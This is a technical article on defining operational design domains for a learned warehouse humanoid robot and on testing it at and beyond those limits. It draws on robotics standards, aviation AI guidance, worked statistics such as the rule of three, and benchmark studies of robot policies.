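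The split between the two standards therefore depends on where people use the robot and who can enter that space. That split is awkward for a warehouse with a trade counter, where a humanoid might carry totes in the back in the morning and bring them out to customers in the afternoon. The draft of ISO 13482 applies to a robot with several intended uses if at least one is within its scope, so the robot's maker would probably have to work with both documents.

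*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather, Keller et al., 2025), a report by a study group at the engineering association IEEE, leaves "humanoid" undefined because requiring two legs or a head would exclude too many machines and accepting any human-like feature would include too many. The report suggests grading all robots on separate scales for physical capability, behaviour and application.

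On the locomotion scale, a level 1 robot stays upright when switched off, a level 2 robot balances actively, and a level 3 robot can also take steps to keep its balance. The warehouse humanoid would be at level 3. The scale for the people a robot has to deal with has four levels: nobody, trained adults, untrained adults, and vulnerable groups such as children and patients. The humanoid would be at level 2 if it dealt only with trained staff. Another scale, for carrying loads, separates robots that assume a known weight from those that measure the load and adjust.

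These scales help a buyer compare machines, but they are too coarse to be an ODD. Two robots at locomotion level 3 might need very different floors. The learning scale is also hard to apply to a fully learned policy that the maker has frozen before sale, because the scale's upper levels combine how much of the behaviour is learned with whether the robot keeps learning in use.

China is planning a larger set of standards. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that a draft government guideline sets 2028 as the target date. For industry, the draft proposes requirements on how well humanoids adapt to "structured and semi-structured" environments, terms that would need measurable definitions before anyone could use them in an ODD. Research is only slightly further along than the standards. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in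 Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concern physical safety, with less work on standardisation.

### A domain for the warehouse humanoid

Until the standards are finished, a maker has to set its own limits and justify them. The following table does this for the invented humanoid. The table is restrictive, so anything it doesn't list, such as stairs, is outside the domain.

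| Attribute | Permitted range | Reason for the limit | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor friction | At least 0.5 | Walking and stopping without slipping | Drag test with the robot's own sole material |
| Slope | Up to 3 degrees | Balance and braking | Survey with a digital level |
| Light | 200 to 1,000 lux | Cameras recognise totes and people | Light meter, by day and by night |
| Payload | Up to 12 kg, including the tote | Balance and joint strength | Scales at the packing station |
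| Objects | Two listed tote types | Known grip and dimensions | Code on each tote |
| Robot's speed | Up to 1 m/s | Stopping distance | Robot's own estimate, checked with an external timer |
| People with access | Trained staff only | They know the rules for working near the robot | Door badges and training records |
| Distance to nearest person | At least 2 m, or the robot stops | Time to stop before contact | Distance sensors, checked with a walking test |

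Friction here means the coefficient of friction, which is the sideways force needed to make the sole slip divided by the force pressing it down. At 0.5, a foot pressing down with 100 newtons slips when the sideways force reaches 50 newtons. Stopping from 1 m/s in half a second takes an average deceleration of 2 m/s², which requires an average coefficient of about 0.2 on a level floor and 0.26 when walking down a 3-degree slope. A limit of 0.5 provides about twice what the slope requires. The robot needs this margin because the sideways force peaks as each foot lands or pushes off.

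Calculation alone cannot justify the limit for a learned policy, since the policy may fail on a floor that the robot is physically able to handle. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 19-kilogram two-legged robot in simulation with friction between 0.4 and 1.2 and an added load of up to 3 kg. The policy then failed every real trial on a sheet of oiled plastic and, separately, with a 15 kg load. After the group collected about half an hour of real data for each condition and retrained the policy, it succeeded in all five trials on the oil and four out of five with the load. The robot's hardware could therefore handle both conditions, and the original limit came from the training. Five trials per condition are too few to set a safety limit, but the results show that motor strength is a poor guide to where a learned policy stops working.

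A maker might respond by training on the widest possible ranges. When Dai and colleagues tried this, with loads up to 20 kg and friction down to 0.05, the simulated robot learned to shuffle along in a deep crouch, which they counted as failure. A version that also estimated conditions from its recent movements did much better. It succeeded in 70 per cent of simulated runs with the heavy load and 95 per cent on the slippery floor, but it followed speed commands less accurately and used more power than the retrained policy. A narrower domain may therefore improve the robot's performance as well as make it easier to test.

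The site should measure friction with an instrument, because the robot may estimate it poorly. In one of Dai and colleagues' simulations, the true value was 0.25, but a standard method estimated 0.89 from the robot's recorded movements. With that estimate, the warehouse humanoid would have classed a dangerous floor as well inside its domain. Staff can drag a weighted block faced with the robot's sole material across each aisle, and repeat the test after cleaning and as the soles wear. If the instrument is accurate to 0.05, they should accept only readings of 0.55 or more.

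The specification has to state the length over which to measure slope, because a ramp that averages 2 degrees may have a metal plate at the top that rises at 8. The robot puts its whole weight on one foot at a time, so the survey should measure slope over about the length of that foot. The specification should also make the units clear. A limit of 3 degrees is a gradient of about 5 per cent, so a ramp built at 10 per cent is nearly twice as steep as the robot can use.

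The lower limit for light depends on how well the cameras detect totes and people in dim aisles, and the upper limit depends on when bright areas start to wash out the image. The maker would set both limits by measuring how often the robot misses a person at each light level. Direct sun through an open dock door can be many times brighter than 1,000 lux, so the site needs a rule about the door. Even within the range, some conditions that a light meter doesn't measure can degrade the camera image. Xinhua mentions reflections and dust as problems for humanoids in factories, and a polished floor at 600 lux can produce a lot of glare.

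A payload limit in kilograms is useful only with the list of totes, because tipping also depends on how far out the robot holds the load. A 12 kg load held 40 cm in front of the body tips the robot forward as strongly as 9.6 kg held at 50 cm. Prather and Keller report that R15.08-1, an American standard for industrial mobile robots, attributes instability only to loads that are too heavy or too far out. The two listed totes roughly fix the distance, but a heavy part that slides from the near side of the tote to the far side moves the weight outwards without changing the total. The maker should either test with shifting loads or require packers to secure them.

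Meeting the access condition depends entirely on the site. The robot can detect a person but not whether that person has had the training, so the maker has to make badge-controlled doors a condition of sale. A visitor will still get in sooner or later, so the 2-metre rule has to work for someone who has never heard of it.

That distance comes from a sum. Assume that a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, a conventional figure in machine safety, while the robot walks towards the person at 1 m/s. Assume also that the robot needs 0.2 seconds to notice and react and 0.5 seconds to stop:

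- The person covers 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12 m.
- The robot covers 1 × 0.2 = 0.20 m before it starts to brake.
- The robot covers ½ × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25 m while braking.

The total is 1.57 m, which leaves 0.43 m between the robot and the person. Both keep moving until the robot responds, so if its reaction time were 0.4 seconds instead of 0.2, the total would be 2.09 m and they would collide. Engineers should therefore measure the reaction time on the real machine, with people approaching from the side and from behind a rack as well as from the front.

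The calculation also assumes that the robot stays upright. Prather and Keller give current humanoids an average height of 163 cm and an average weight of 66 kg. If such a robot toppled forwards, it would hit a person who had walked to within 0.43 m of it. It would fall short of someone who had stopped 2 m away, though perhaps not by much if it was holding out a tote. The 2-metre limit is therefore reasonable protection against the robot walking into people, but much weaker protection against it falling on them. The maker needs separate evidence that the robot rarely falls when it stops suddenly.

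As written, the table also lets the robot carry 12 kg at full speed down a 3-degree slope on the most slippery permitted floor. If the maker cannot support that combination, it should add a conditional rule, like the taxi's lower speed limit in rain.

### A separate domain for the learned component

The table describes the whole robot, but the robot's neural network receives pixels, joint angles and perhaps a sentence, not a figure in lux or a coefficient of friction. Aviation regulators have addressed this by asking for a second, more detailed specification. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, set out the idea in a concept paper in March 2024.

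EASA uses "operational domain" for the conditions in which the whole system is designed to work, which road engineers would call the ODD. It uses "operational design domain" only for the component that contains the machine learning. The component's domain adds detail to the system's, because a description of the weather or the airport is not enough to guide the choice of training data. Developers use this more detailed domain to select, collect and prepare that data, and to monitor the component's inputs in service. EASA also expects conditional limits, which it calls correlated ranges.

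For the warehouse humanoid, the system-level row "200 to 1,000 lux" would become several rows for the vision component. These might set limits on image brightness, blur, glare, distance to the tote, and how much of the tote another object may hide. The component-level rows should also cover camera height and tilt, and the wording of instructions. The maker could list permitted phrases, or define a set of commands and test many ways of saying each one.

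The difficult step is showing that every floor and lamp the system-level table allows will produce images within the component's limits. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on translating the system's assumptions into requirements for the learned component, and applies safety-by-design methods to close that gap.

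A learned component's domain should also include distributions, because ranges alone can hide gaps in the data, as with the delivery robot's temperatures. EASA asks for data that is sufficient and representative, and nobody can judge whether data is representative without knowing how often each condition occurs. For example, the domain could require at least 10 per cent of the training images to come from each of eight 100-lux bands. These minimums would account for 80 per cent of the data and leave the rest for the most common conditions.

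Distributions matter for safety claims as well. Suppose the humanoid drops a tote once in 10,000 trips in bright aisles and once in 500 in dim ones, and that 2 per cent of its trips are in dim aisles. It drops about 1.4 totes per 10,000 trips. If the warehouse adds a night shift that raises the share of trips in dim aisles to half, the rate rises to 10.5. The robot now drops totes more than seven times as often, but a specification that gives only ranges would show no change, because every trip is still between 200 and 1,000 lux.

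None of this is binding yet, even for aircraft. EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, lists the steps so far. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, and AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. The 2024 concept paper also leaves out reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method Dai and colleagues used to train their robot to walk. EASA addressed this method in a new draft in June 2026, so its guidance most relevant to a walking robot is also its newest and least settled.

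### Can a general-purpose robot have a domain?

Makers promote humanoids as machines that can do almost any job a person can. One objection is that an ODD needs a known function, which a general-purpose robot doesn't have. Any single set of limits will be too strict for some jobs and too loose for others. A friction limit of 0.5 is sensible when the humanoid is carrying 12 kg, but it would also stop the robot from mopping up the spill that made the floor slippery. Prather and Keller give the objection some support in their report. They warn that humanoid behaviour depends so heavily on control software that a standard set of tests for new combinations of task, robot and environment would be very broad, and might barely be practical.

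The usual reply is that each task can have its own domain. Felske and colleagues do this for the harvester, whose ODD can contain one smaller ODD for driving and others for the work. Damp grain prevents harvesting, for instance, but does not make it unsafe to drive home. For a robot with several tasks, the specification becomes a set of permitted pairs, each made up of a task k and a combination of conditions x:

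ODD = {(k, x) : x ∈ ODDₖ}

Pairing each task with its own conditions keeps the limits for one task from being applied to another. Suppose the robot may mop floors with a friction coefficient as low as 0.3, because it moves slowly and carries nothing while mopping. If the maker merged the conditions for mopping and carrying into one list, the robot would also be allowed to carry 12 kg across a wet floor. With the conditions paired to tasks, it may enter the wet aisle only to mop.

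This answers much of the objection, but only if the tasks are separate and nothing happens between them, which may not be true for a learned robot. If the same network performs all the tasks, retraining it to mop may change how it carries totes, and the earlier test results may no longer apply. A robot that has to put down a tote before it can pick up a mop is also briefly doing neither job, and with ten tasks there are 90 possible changes from one to another. The specification has to list which changes the robot may make, and where.

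The remaining assumption is that the robot correctly identifies its task. If a worker says "sort out aisle four", a learned component has to determine whether that means mopping, moving totes or a task not on the list. If it picks the wrong task, the robot applies the wrong limits to everything that follows. The component that interprets instructions therefore needs its own domain and tests, and the robot should request clarification when the interpretation is uncertain.

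A maker can answer the objection for a robot with a fixed list of tasks, however long, by testing each task and retesting them all after retraining. But nobody can write limits for a task that nobody has thought of, so the objection holds for a robot that will attempt anything a user can put into words. EASA suggests that regulators ask applicants what the system should not be used for, and the maker of such a robot would have no good answer. Under the restrictive default, the maker can answer that the robot should not be used for anything unlisted, though this weakens the sales pitch. If someone asks the warehouse humanoid to fetch a ladder, it should refuse, even if it could probably lift one, because the only loads listed are the two totes.

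## What tests in ordinary conditions can and cannot show

With a written domain, the maker of the warehouse humanoid can test whether the robot is safe inside it. The obvious test is to have the robot do its normal job. Suppose it carries totes through a working warehouse 1,000 times, with typical loads on mostly dry floors, and never falls. That result is encouraging, but a robot that falls on average once in every 2,000 runs would, more often than not, also complete 1,000 runs without a fall.

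### The rule of three

How bad could the robot be and still pass? Let p be the chance of a fall on any one run, and assume that it is the same on every run and that no run affects another. The chance of getting through n runs without a fall is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

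When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

For 1,000 tote runs the bound is 0.3 per cent per run. At the 500 runs a day the warehouse might need, that allows 1.5 falls a day, or more than ten a week. California's minimum of 50,000 test miles gives a bound of one crash per 16,700 miles, even if the car never crashes during the test. At that rate, someone who drove 12,000 miles a year would crash about every 17 months.

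The bound is the highest fall rate that is still reasonably plausible given the record, not an estimate of the true rate, which may be far lower. A maker who wants 99 per cent confidence from the same runs has to accept a higher bound, about 4.6/n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a note on small medical trials, recommends a formula of this kind because it lets researchers choose the confidence level.

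A single fall in n runs raises the 95 per cent upper bound on the fall rate to about 4.7/n. Even after fixing the cause, the maker cannot drop the failed run from a test of 1,000 and report the other 999 as a test without a fall.

Drug researchers use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. It entered the medical literature in 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long. Similarly, if the warehouse's log records only falls, it will not show that a robot stumbled and caught itself on a rack.

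### Why road deaths need so many miles

The rule can be rearranged to give the length of test needed to support a claim, n = 3/p. American roads see roughly one death per 100 million miles, so a company would need about 300 million miles without a death to show that its cars are no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take nearly 14 years to cover that distance.

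Kalra and Paddock's RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016) made this argument well known. It concluded that demonstrating the reliability of self-driving cars in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions. Existing fleets would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far, so test driving alone could not show that the cars were reliable before they went on sale.

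More ambitious claims require more miles. To measure a death rate to within 20 per cent, a company needs data covering about 96 deaths, because the random scatter in a count is roughly its square root. At one death per 100 million miles, that means 9.6 billion miles of driving.

At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, and Paddock told Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, that even 10 million would not support statistical conclusions about safety. Waymo's robotaxis have since driven far more than that. It also takes less driving to measure the rate of more common events. In a discussion among safety engineers, one read RAND's graph as requiring about a million miles to show that a car crashes no more often than a human driver. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Thomas, 2016) added that the miles must cover the same range and frequency of conditions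 as the human driving.

The humanoid has the same problem with serious injuries. To show that they happen less than once per 10 million runs, the maker would need 30 million runs without a serious injury, which would take 164 years at 500 runs a day.

### One wet patch

Adding more runs is an inefficient way to find a problem that occurs only in a rare condition. Suppose the humanoid meets a wet patch on 1 run in 500 and falls half the time when it does. At 500 runs a day, it would fall once every two days on average, or once in 1,000 runs, which no warehouse would tolerate.

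The 1,000-run test still has a good chance of missing it. The probability of seeing no fall is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or 37 per cent. In about 14 per cent of such tests the robot never meets a wet patch at all. The maker could instead wet a stretch of floor and send the robot across it 20 times:

| Test | Chance of seeing no fall |
|---|---|
| 1,000 ordinary runs | 37% |
| 3,000 ordinary runs | 5% |
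| 20 runs on a wet floor | About 1 in a million |

The 20 runs would take an hour or two, but someone first has to think of testing with water. The advantage also shrinks if the robot falls less often. If it fell on only a tenth of its wet crossings, 20 runs would have a 12 per cent chance of missing the problem, and the maker would need 29 runs to reduce that chance to 5 per cent.

The rule of three also applies to subgroups of runs. A typical 1,000-run test includes two wet crossings. The 3/n shortcut does not work for such small numbers, but solving the original equation, (1 − p)² = 0.05, gives p = 0.78. If the robot completes the test with no falls, its fall rate is therefore limited to 0.3 per cent across all runs, but its rate on wet crossings could still be as high as 78 per cent.

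A wet patch may lower floor friction below the domain's limit of 0.5. The robot should then detect that it has left the domain and stop, but a test in ordinary conditions would just as easily miss a failure to do so.

### Assumptions that learned robots break

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, that the software stays the same and that the test conditions match the conditions of use. A learned policy makes all three assumptions harder to satisfy.

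Runs are not independent when they resemble each other too closely. Given almost the same images, a network usually produces almost the same actions, so the thousandth trip down one aisle under the same lamps adds little information to the first. Conditions in the warehouse may also vary more from day to day than from run to run. If the state of the floor depends on how the cleaners left it overnight, 1,000 runs at 500 a day cover only two states of the floor.

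Retraining breaks the assumption about software, since it may change behaviour that earlier runs had tested. Strictly, the count of clean runs returns to zero. A maker who updates the policy every month gets at most 15,000 runs per version from this warehouse, too few to support a bound below one failure in 5,000 runs. Pooling runs from many sites would help if their conditions are similar.

Unrepresentative conditions are the most serious problem, because extra runs cannot correct for them. The Stanford thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) identifies open-ended variability, distribution shift and compounding errors as together undermining learned robots in use. Errors compound when a slightly wrong action puts the robot in a slightly unfamiliar position, where its next action is likely to be worse. The risk can therefore grow during a run, and a hundred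 short test runs may be easier for the robot than ten long ones that cover the same total distance.

### A bicycle robot in the laboratory and on the trail

Test results can differ greatly from real performance, as they did for the Ultra Mobility Vehicle, a two-wheeled robot that balances, steers and jumps under a learned policy. In 2026 it raced down a mountain-bike trail in Zurich. For *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026) trained the policy in simulation, where they randomised conditions such as friction, the robot's weight and sensor noise, and occasionally shoved the robot.

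To see what the randomisation contributed, they trained another policy without it. They then ran 4,000 simulated robots at each of five difficulty levels, with the randomisation switched off for everyone. These are the shares that survived:

| Difficulty | Trained with randomisation | Trained without |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (easiest) | 94% | 95% |
| 1 | 93% | 97% |
| 2 | 92% | 97% |
| 3 | 86% | 94% |
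| 4 (hardest) | 78% | 88% |

In simulation, the policy trained without randomisation did better at every level. On the real robot, policies trained that way caused strong vibrations and an immediate fall. The simulated test ranked the two training methods in the wrong order because it used exactly the same conditions as the training without randomisation. With 4,000 robots per level, random error was under two percentage points, and a larger test in the same conditions would have reduced that error without correcting the ranking.

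The comparison is limited because Jenelten and colleagues report one random seed and do not count the hardware falls. They also trained the randomised policy in the table for less time than the policies they took to the trail. The hardware results therefore compare two ways of training, though these limits do not easily explain an instant fall.

Even a policy that transfers well from simulation may perform worse on the real robot. On an indoor course with a slalom, a ramp, a gap and a staircase, one policy succeeded in 99 per cent of simulated runs and 8 of 10 real ones. With only ten real runs, the true success rate could lie anywhere between about 44 and 97 per cent. But a robot that succeeded 99 per cent of the time would fail twice or more in only about one in 230 sets of ten runs, so the difference is unlikely to be bad luck. During development, the simulated robot had also found a way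 onto the stairs that involved hitting the front edge with its rear wheel, which worked in simulation but burst tyres and broke rims on the real machine.

A test on real hardware may still not represent the conditions in which a robot will be used. One robot completed 130 consecutive laps of a flat indoor circuit marked out in white fleece, a distance of about 3.2 kilometres. By the rule of three, this gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about one fall per kilometre on that circuit. On a trail, using a policy trained by the same method, half the runs ended within about 74 metres.

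The trail also changed. On 8 April the robot covered a median of 77 metres on the lower section. By 24 April the trees had new leaves, the light was patchier, and the median was 25 metres. The vision system, trained on the trail in its earlier state, now marked 12 per cent of the path the robot drove as impassable, up from 3 per cent. The group recorded new footage, retrained the vision system and improved how it filled gaps in its map, and in May the median on that section rose to 74 metres. Testing only on 8 April would have given an accurate result that no longer held about two weeks later.

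Jenelten and colleagues sorted 67 falls by cause. The robot left the track in 23, slipped on dry gravel in 20, hit roots, thin trunks or other narrow obstacles in 14, and misread the shape of the ground in 10. It slipped even though training had varied friction between 0.5 and 1.2, so similar training may not prevent slips in the warehouse.

### Robot arms when something moves

Studies of robot arms have tested many more models for the same weakness. Most concern vision-language-action models, networks that take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. These models are usually tested on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bottle in a basket, and the leading ones now score above 95 per cent. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks differ from the training tasks only in the objects' starting positions,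 by amounts too small to see.

Zhou and colleagues made larger changes and found that some models had memorised movements. When they removed the bottle of salad dressing, the arm still reached for the bottle's usual place and grasped the air. When they put a tin of soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup. Replacing the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd" made almost no difference. A humanoid that reached for where totes usually stand, whether or not any were there, would pass every ordinary test in a tidy warehouse.

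*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on variants of the same tasks, changing the camera's position, the arm's starting pose, the wording, the lighting, the background, the sensor noise or the layout of the objects. Changes to the camera's position and the starting pose mattered most. The success rate of π0, a widely used model, fell from 94 per cent to 16 per cent when the camera was moved and to 7 per cent when the arm started in a different pose.

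Their results also show that tests in ordinary conditions can understate how much a design choice matters. In ordinary conditions, a model called OpenVLA-OFT scored 97.1 per cent with a camera on the arm's wrist and 95.3 per cent without it, a difference small enough that an engineer might remove the wrist camera to save money. When the main camera moved, the model scored 59.7 per cent with the wrist camera and 16.8 per cent without it.

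Models have improved a great deal since then, though unevenly. Liang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *CogACT2*, compare their own model with about twenty others. Some of the success rates, in per cent, are:

| Model | Ordinary LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus, all changes | LIBERO-Plus, camera moved | LIBERO-PRO, objects moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 84.4 | 78.4 | 28.2 |
| 4D-WAM | 98.6 | 71.0 | 45.2 | 3.1 |
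| UniWAM | 99.2 | 92.6 | 92.0 | No result |
| OpenWAM-α | 99.3 | 69.2 | 33.8 | 23.7 |
| CogACT2 | 99.4 | 94.6 | 91.1 | 32.7 |

The best models now handle most of the changes that made earlier models fail in 2025. Larger shifts in object position are still hard, as are new tasks in familiar scenes, at which CogACT2 succeeds 33.5 per cent of the time. The ordinary score reflects little of this. UniWAM and OpenWAM-α differ by 0.1 points on the ordinary test and by more than 23 on LIBERO-Plus.

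A model that copes with one change may not cope with another. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), one model's success rate drops by only half a percentage point with sensor noise, but it succeeds just 9.8 per cent of the time when the camera is moved. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeds 96.2 per cent of the time when the arm starts in a new pose, but 58.4 per cent when the layout changes. The size of the change also matters. In *Leap-VLA* (2026), success falls from 80.4 per cent at the mildest of five levels to 53.3 per cent at the most severe. In *RoboSeed* (2026), one model fails about 1 in 31 ordinary runs (65 of 2,000) and about 1 in 5 altered ones (2,003 of 10,030).

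An ordinary test can even favour the wrong model, as it did with the bicycle. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, trained a general reasoning model by trial and error. It scores only 74.4 per cent on ordinary LIBERO, well below π0.5. Given a new task in a familiar scene, it succeeds 57.4 per cent of the time, against 0.75 per cent for π0.5. (Liang and colleagues list 25.3 per cent for π0.5 on changed tasks, so such figures are safest to compare within a single study.)

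Much of the weakness comes from narrow training. On RoboTwin 2.0, another simulated benchmark, the model Fast-WAM succeeded in 77.8 per cent of tidy scenes and 1.9 per cent of varied ones when trained only on tidy scenes. After training that also included varied scenes, it succeeded in 91.8 per cent of varied scenes. A maker can therefore fix many of these failures once it knows about them. But it can add only the variations it has thought of, and an ordinary test would not show that any were missing.

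All these results come from simulated arms at a table, where a failure means an unfinished task and is usually harmless. *DIVA* (2026) notes that each of the 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants gets one run per evaluation, so the results are good averages but poor evidence about any single variant. The researchers also chose the changes without reference to a declared domain. A warehouse that bolts the camera in place and checks its angle every morning could reasonably exclude large camera shifts from its domain, but not slight changes in where the totes stand.

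### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard, offers a way to think about what a test programme has and hasn't covered. It deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for example because the designers overlooked a condition or the sensors were not good enough for it. It also includes reasonably foreseeable misuse. The standard divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them, which gives four areas. Applied to the humanoid, they might look like this:

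| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A light tote on a dry, bright aisle | A person stepping out from behind a rack |
| Unknown | A flickering lamp that nobody has noticed and the robot tolerates | The wet patch, before anyone tests it |

The developers' job is to shrink both hazardous areas until the remaining risk is acceptable. Twenty runs on a wet floor turn an unknown hazard into a known one. If the maker then retrains the robot so that it crosses wet floors reliably, or the site finds a dependable way to keep the floor dry, the scenario remains known but is no longer hazardous.

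Most testing time in ordinary conditions goes to scenarios already known to be harmless. The tests do reveal unknown hazards, but only as often as those hazards occur in the warehouse, so they reveal the common ones first. Nobody can list the hazards that remain unknown.

Good–Turing estimation uses the number of kinds of incident seen exactly once in testing to estimate the chance that the next run will bring a new kind. If 1,000 runs produce 12 kinds of incident that each happened once, that chance is about 12 in 1,000. At 500 runs a day, the maker should expect around six new kinds of incident on the first day of use and should probably keep testing. The estimate relies on the same assumptions as the rule of three and fails in the same way if the warehouse changes.

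### What ordinary tests do well

Ordinary tests are still necessary because most of the robot's runs will be in ordinary conditions, where even a rare fault matters. If the humanoid fell once in 500 runs on dry floors, it would fall once a day, twice as often as it falls on the wet patch. A team that tested only wet floors and dim corners could miss this fault.

Tests in ordinary conditions are also the natural way to catch a regression, which is an update that makes something worse. Suppose the old policy dropped 10 totes in 1,000 runs and the new one drops 30. That difference is too large to put down to chance, so the maker should hold back the update. A rise from 10 to 15 could easily be luck, so detecting small regressions takes more runs, which simulation can supply cheaply. The team also needs to keep using new test runs, because if it adjusts the policy until it passes the same 1,000,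 the test will have the same problem as LIBERO.

Comparing robots with people also requires ordinary conditions. Thomas pointed out that a fair comparison between a robotaxi and human drivers needs the mix of roads, weather and traffic that both encounter. Staged emergencies on a track cannot provide that mix. The warehouse could compare the humanoid's dropped totes with those of staff working the same aisles on the same shifts.

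Finally, ordinary running measures exposure, meaning how often each condition occurs. The wet-floor test shows that the robot falls on half its crossings, but not whether it will fall once a day or once a year. To estimate that, the maker also needs to know how often wet patches occur, here on 1 run in 500. A 1,000-run test measures this poorly, since two wet patches in 1,000 runs are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 140 to 1 in 4,100. The maker can also measure exposure without the robot, using the warehouse's cleaning records, which may already cover several years, or counts that staff could start before the robot arrives.

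## Designing tests at the limits and just beyond them

The warehouse humanoid would meet about two wet patches in 1,000 ordinary runs, and might never meet a floor with a friction coefficient of exactly 0.5. The maker has to create such conditions on purpose to test the robot at the limits of the domain. It ranks the attributes, chooses and combines test values, sets a pass criterion, chooses between simulation and hardware, and decides how many runs to do. It should write these decisions down before the first run, because a team that has seen the results will be tempted to pick a criterion that the robot meets.

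### Ranking attributes and choosing values

The ranking depends on hazard, the harm that could follow if the robot passes a limit, and on exposure, how often it comes near one. On the earlier figures, wet patches make the robot fall once every two days. Suppose packers overfill 1 tote in 250 and the robot falls with 1 in 20 of those. At 500 runs a day, overfilled totes cause a fall only once every ten days, so friction comes first. Slope can come late because one survey measures the ramps and they rarely change.

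The maker has to guess the fall rates at this stage and should redo the ranking once it has measured them. Any condition that could kill someone should stay near the top of the list, however rare it is. A person may kneel beside the robot's path only once a year, but the robot could fall on them.

For each limit, the maker then picks one value just inside, one on the limit, one just outside and one well outside:

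| Attribute | Just inside | On the limit | Just outside | Well outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor friction | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Payload | 11.5 kg | 12 kg | 12.5 kg | 14 kg |

The domain permits friction of "at least 0.5" and payload "up to 12 kg", so tests at exactly 0.5 and 12 kg are inside it. The friction values are 0.05 apart because the instrument is accurate only to 0.05, and closer values would be hard to tell apart. Scales are much more precise, so the payload steps can follow what packers might do. A load of 12.5 kg represents one extra item in the tote, and 14 kg represents a packer ignoring the scales.

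Designing tests at and just beyond the limits depends on a specification that states those limits as numbers. Felske and colleagues point out that clearly defined boundaries also let a team assess how much of the domain its tests cover.

### Combining attributes

Testing one attribute at a time misses corner cases, but testing every combination is impractical. If the maker adds camera tilt and the wording of instructions to the eight attributes in the humanoid's table, the ten attributes with four values each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. At three minutes a run, testing each combination once would take about six years without a break.

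Combination testing covers every pair of values instead. In the commonest version, any two values of any two attributes appear together in at least one run. Here is a small example with three attributes and two permitted values of each:

| Run | Friction | Payload | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 12 kg | 200 lux |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6 kg | 600 lux |
| 3 | 0.8 | 12 kg | 600 lux |
| 4 | 0.8 | 6 kg | 200 lux |

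There are eight possible combinations, but these four runs include every pair of values. The saving grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten attributes with four values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, which makes 720 in all. A single run covers 45 of them, so at least 16 runs are needed. Some overlap is unavoidable, and in practice the sets that software builds contain a few dozen runs.

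The method can miss dangerous combinations of three values. If the maker swaps 200 and 600 lux throughout the last column of the small table, the four runs still cover every pair. But they no longer include the heaviest tote on the most slippery floor in the dimmest light, the combination most likely to make the robot fall. With ten attributes there are 7,680 combinations of three values, and 30 runs can cover at most 3,600 of them. The maker should therefore manually add the combinations it considers most dangerous.

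A test set of this kind usually includes each combination only once, so a combination that makes the robot fall one time in ten will probably pass. It also doesn't cover sequences of events, such as three hours of moving heavy totes that heats the motors before the robot reaches a ramp.

All four values of each attribute in the set should be inside the domain. If a run has an overweight tote and a wet floor, the robot may refuse the tote and never reach the wet floor, so the testers learn nothing about whether it can detect the water. They should test values outside the domain one attribute at a time, keeping every other attribute within it.

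### A pass criterion for each side

Inside its domain, the humanoid has to do the task safely. Outside, it has to recognise that it has left the domain, or at least fail without harm. The same behaviour can therefore be a pass on one side and a failure on the other:

| What the robot does | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the task safely | Pass | Not a pass |
| Refuses or stops safely and reports the reason | Fail | Pass |
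| Does not detect the exit, but fails without harm | Fail | Pass, with a note |
| Falls, drops the tote or hits someone | Fail | Fail |

Suppose the robot picks up the 14 kg tote and delivers it. It did not detect the excess weight, so it might also have tried to carry 16 kg. Testers should record such runs separately, although the sales team may want to count them as successes. They are evidence that the motors have strength to spare, but not that the robot will stop when it should.

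If the tests set pass criteria on both sides of a limit, a robot cannot pass by never stopping or by always stopping. The maker also has to define "without harm" in advance. A robot that slides, catches itself and puts the tote down has failed without harm, but a fall in an empty aisle does not count as harmless, because the aisle was empty only by chance.

Results close to the limit depend on how accurately the robot can measure the attribute. Suppose it weighs totes to within 0.4 kg and refuses any it measures at more than 12 kg. It will accept every 11.5 kg tote and refuse every 12.5 kg one, but it will refuse some that weigh exactly 12 kg, which counts as a failure. The simplest remedy is to lower the written limit to 11.5 kg and leave the robot's threshold unchanged.

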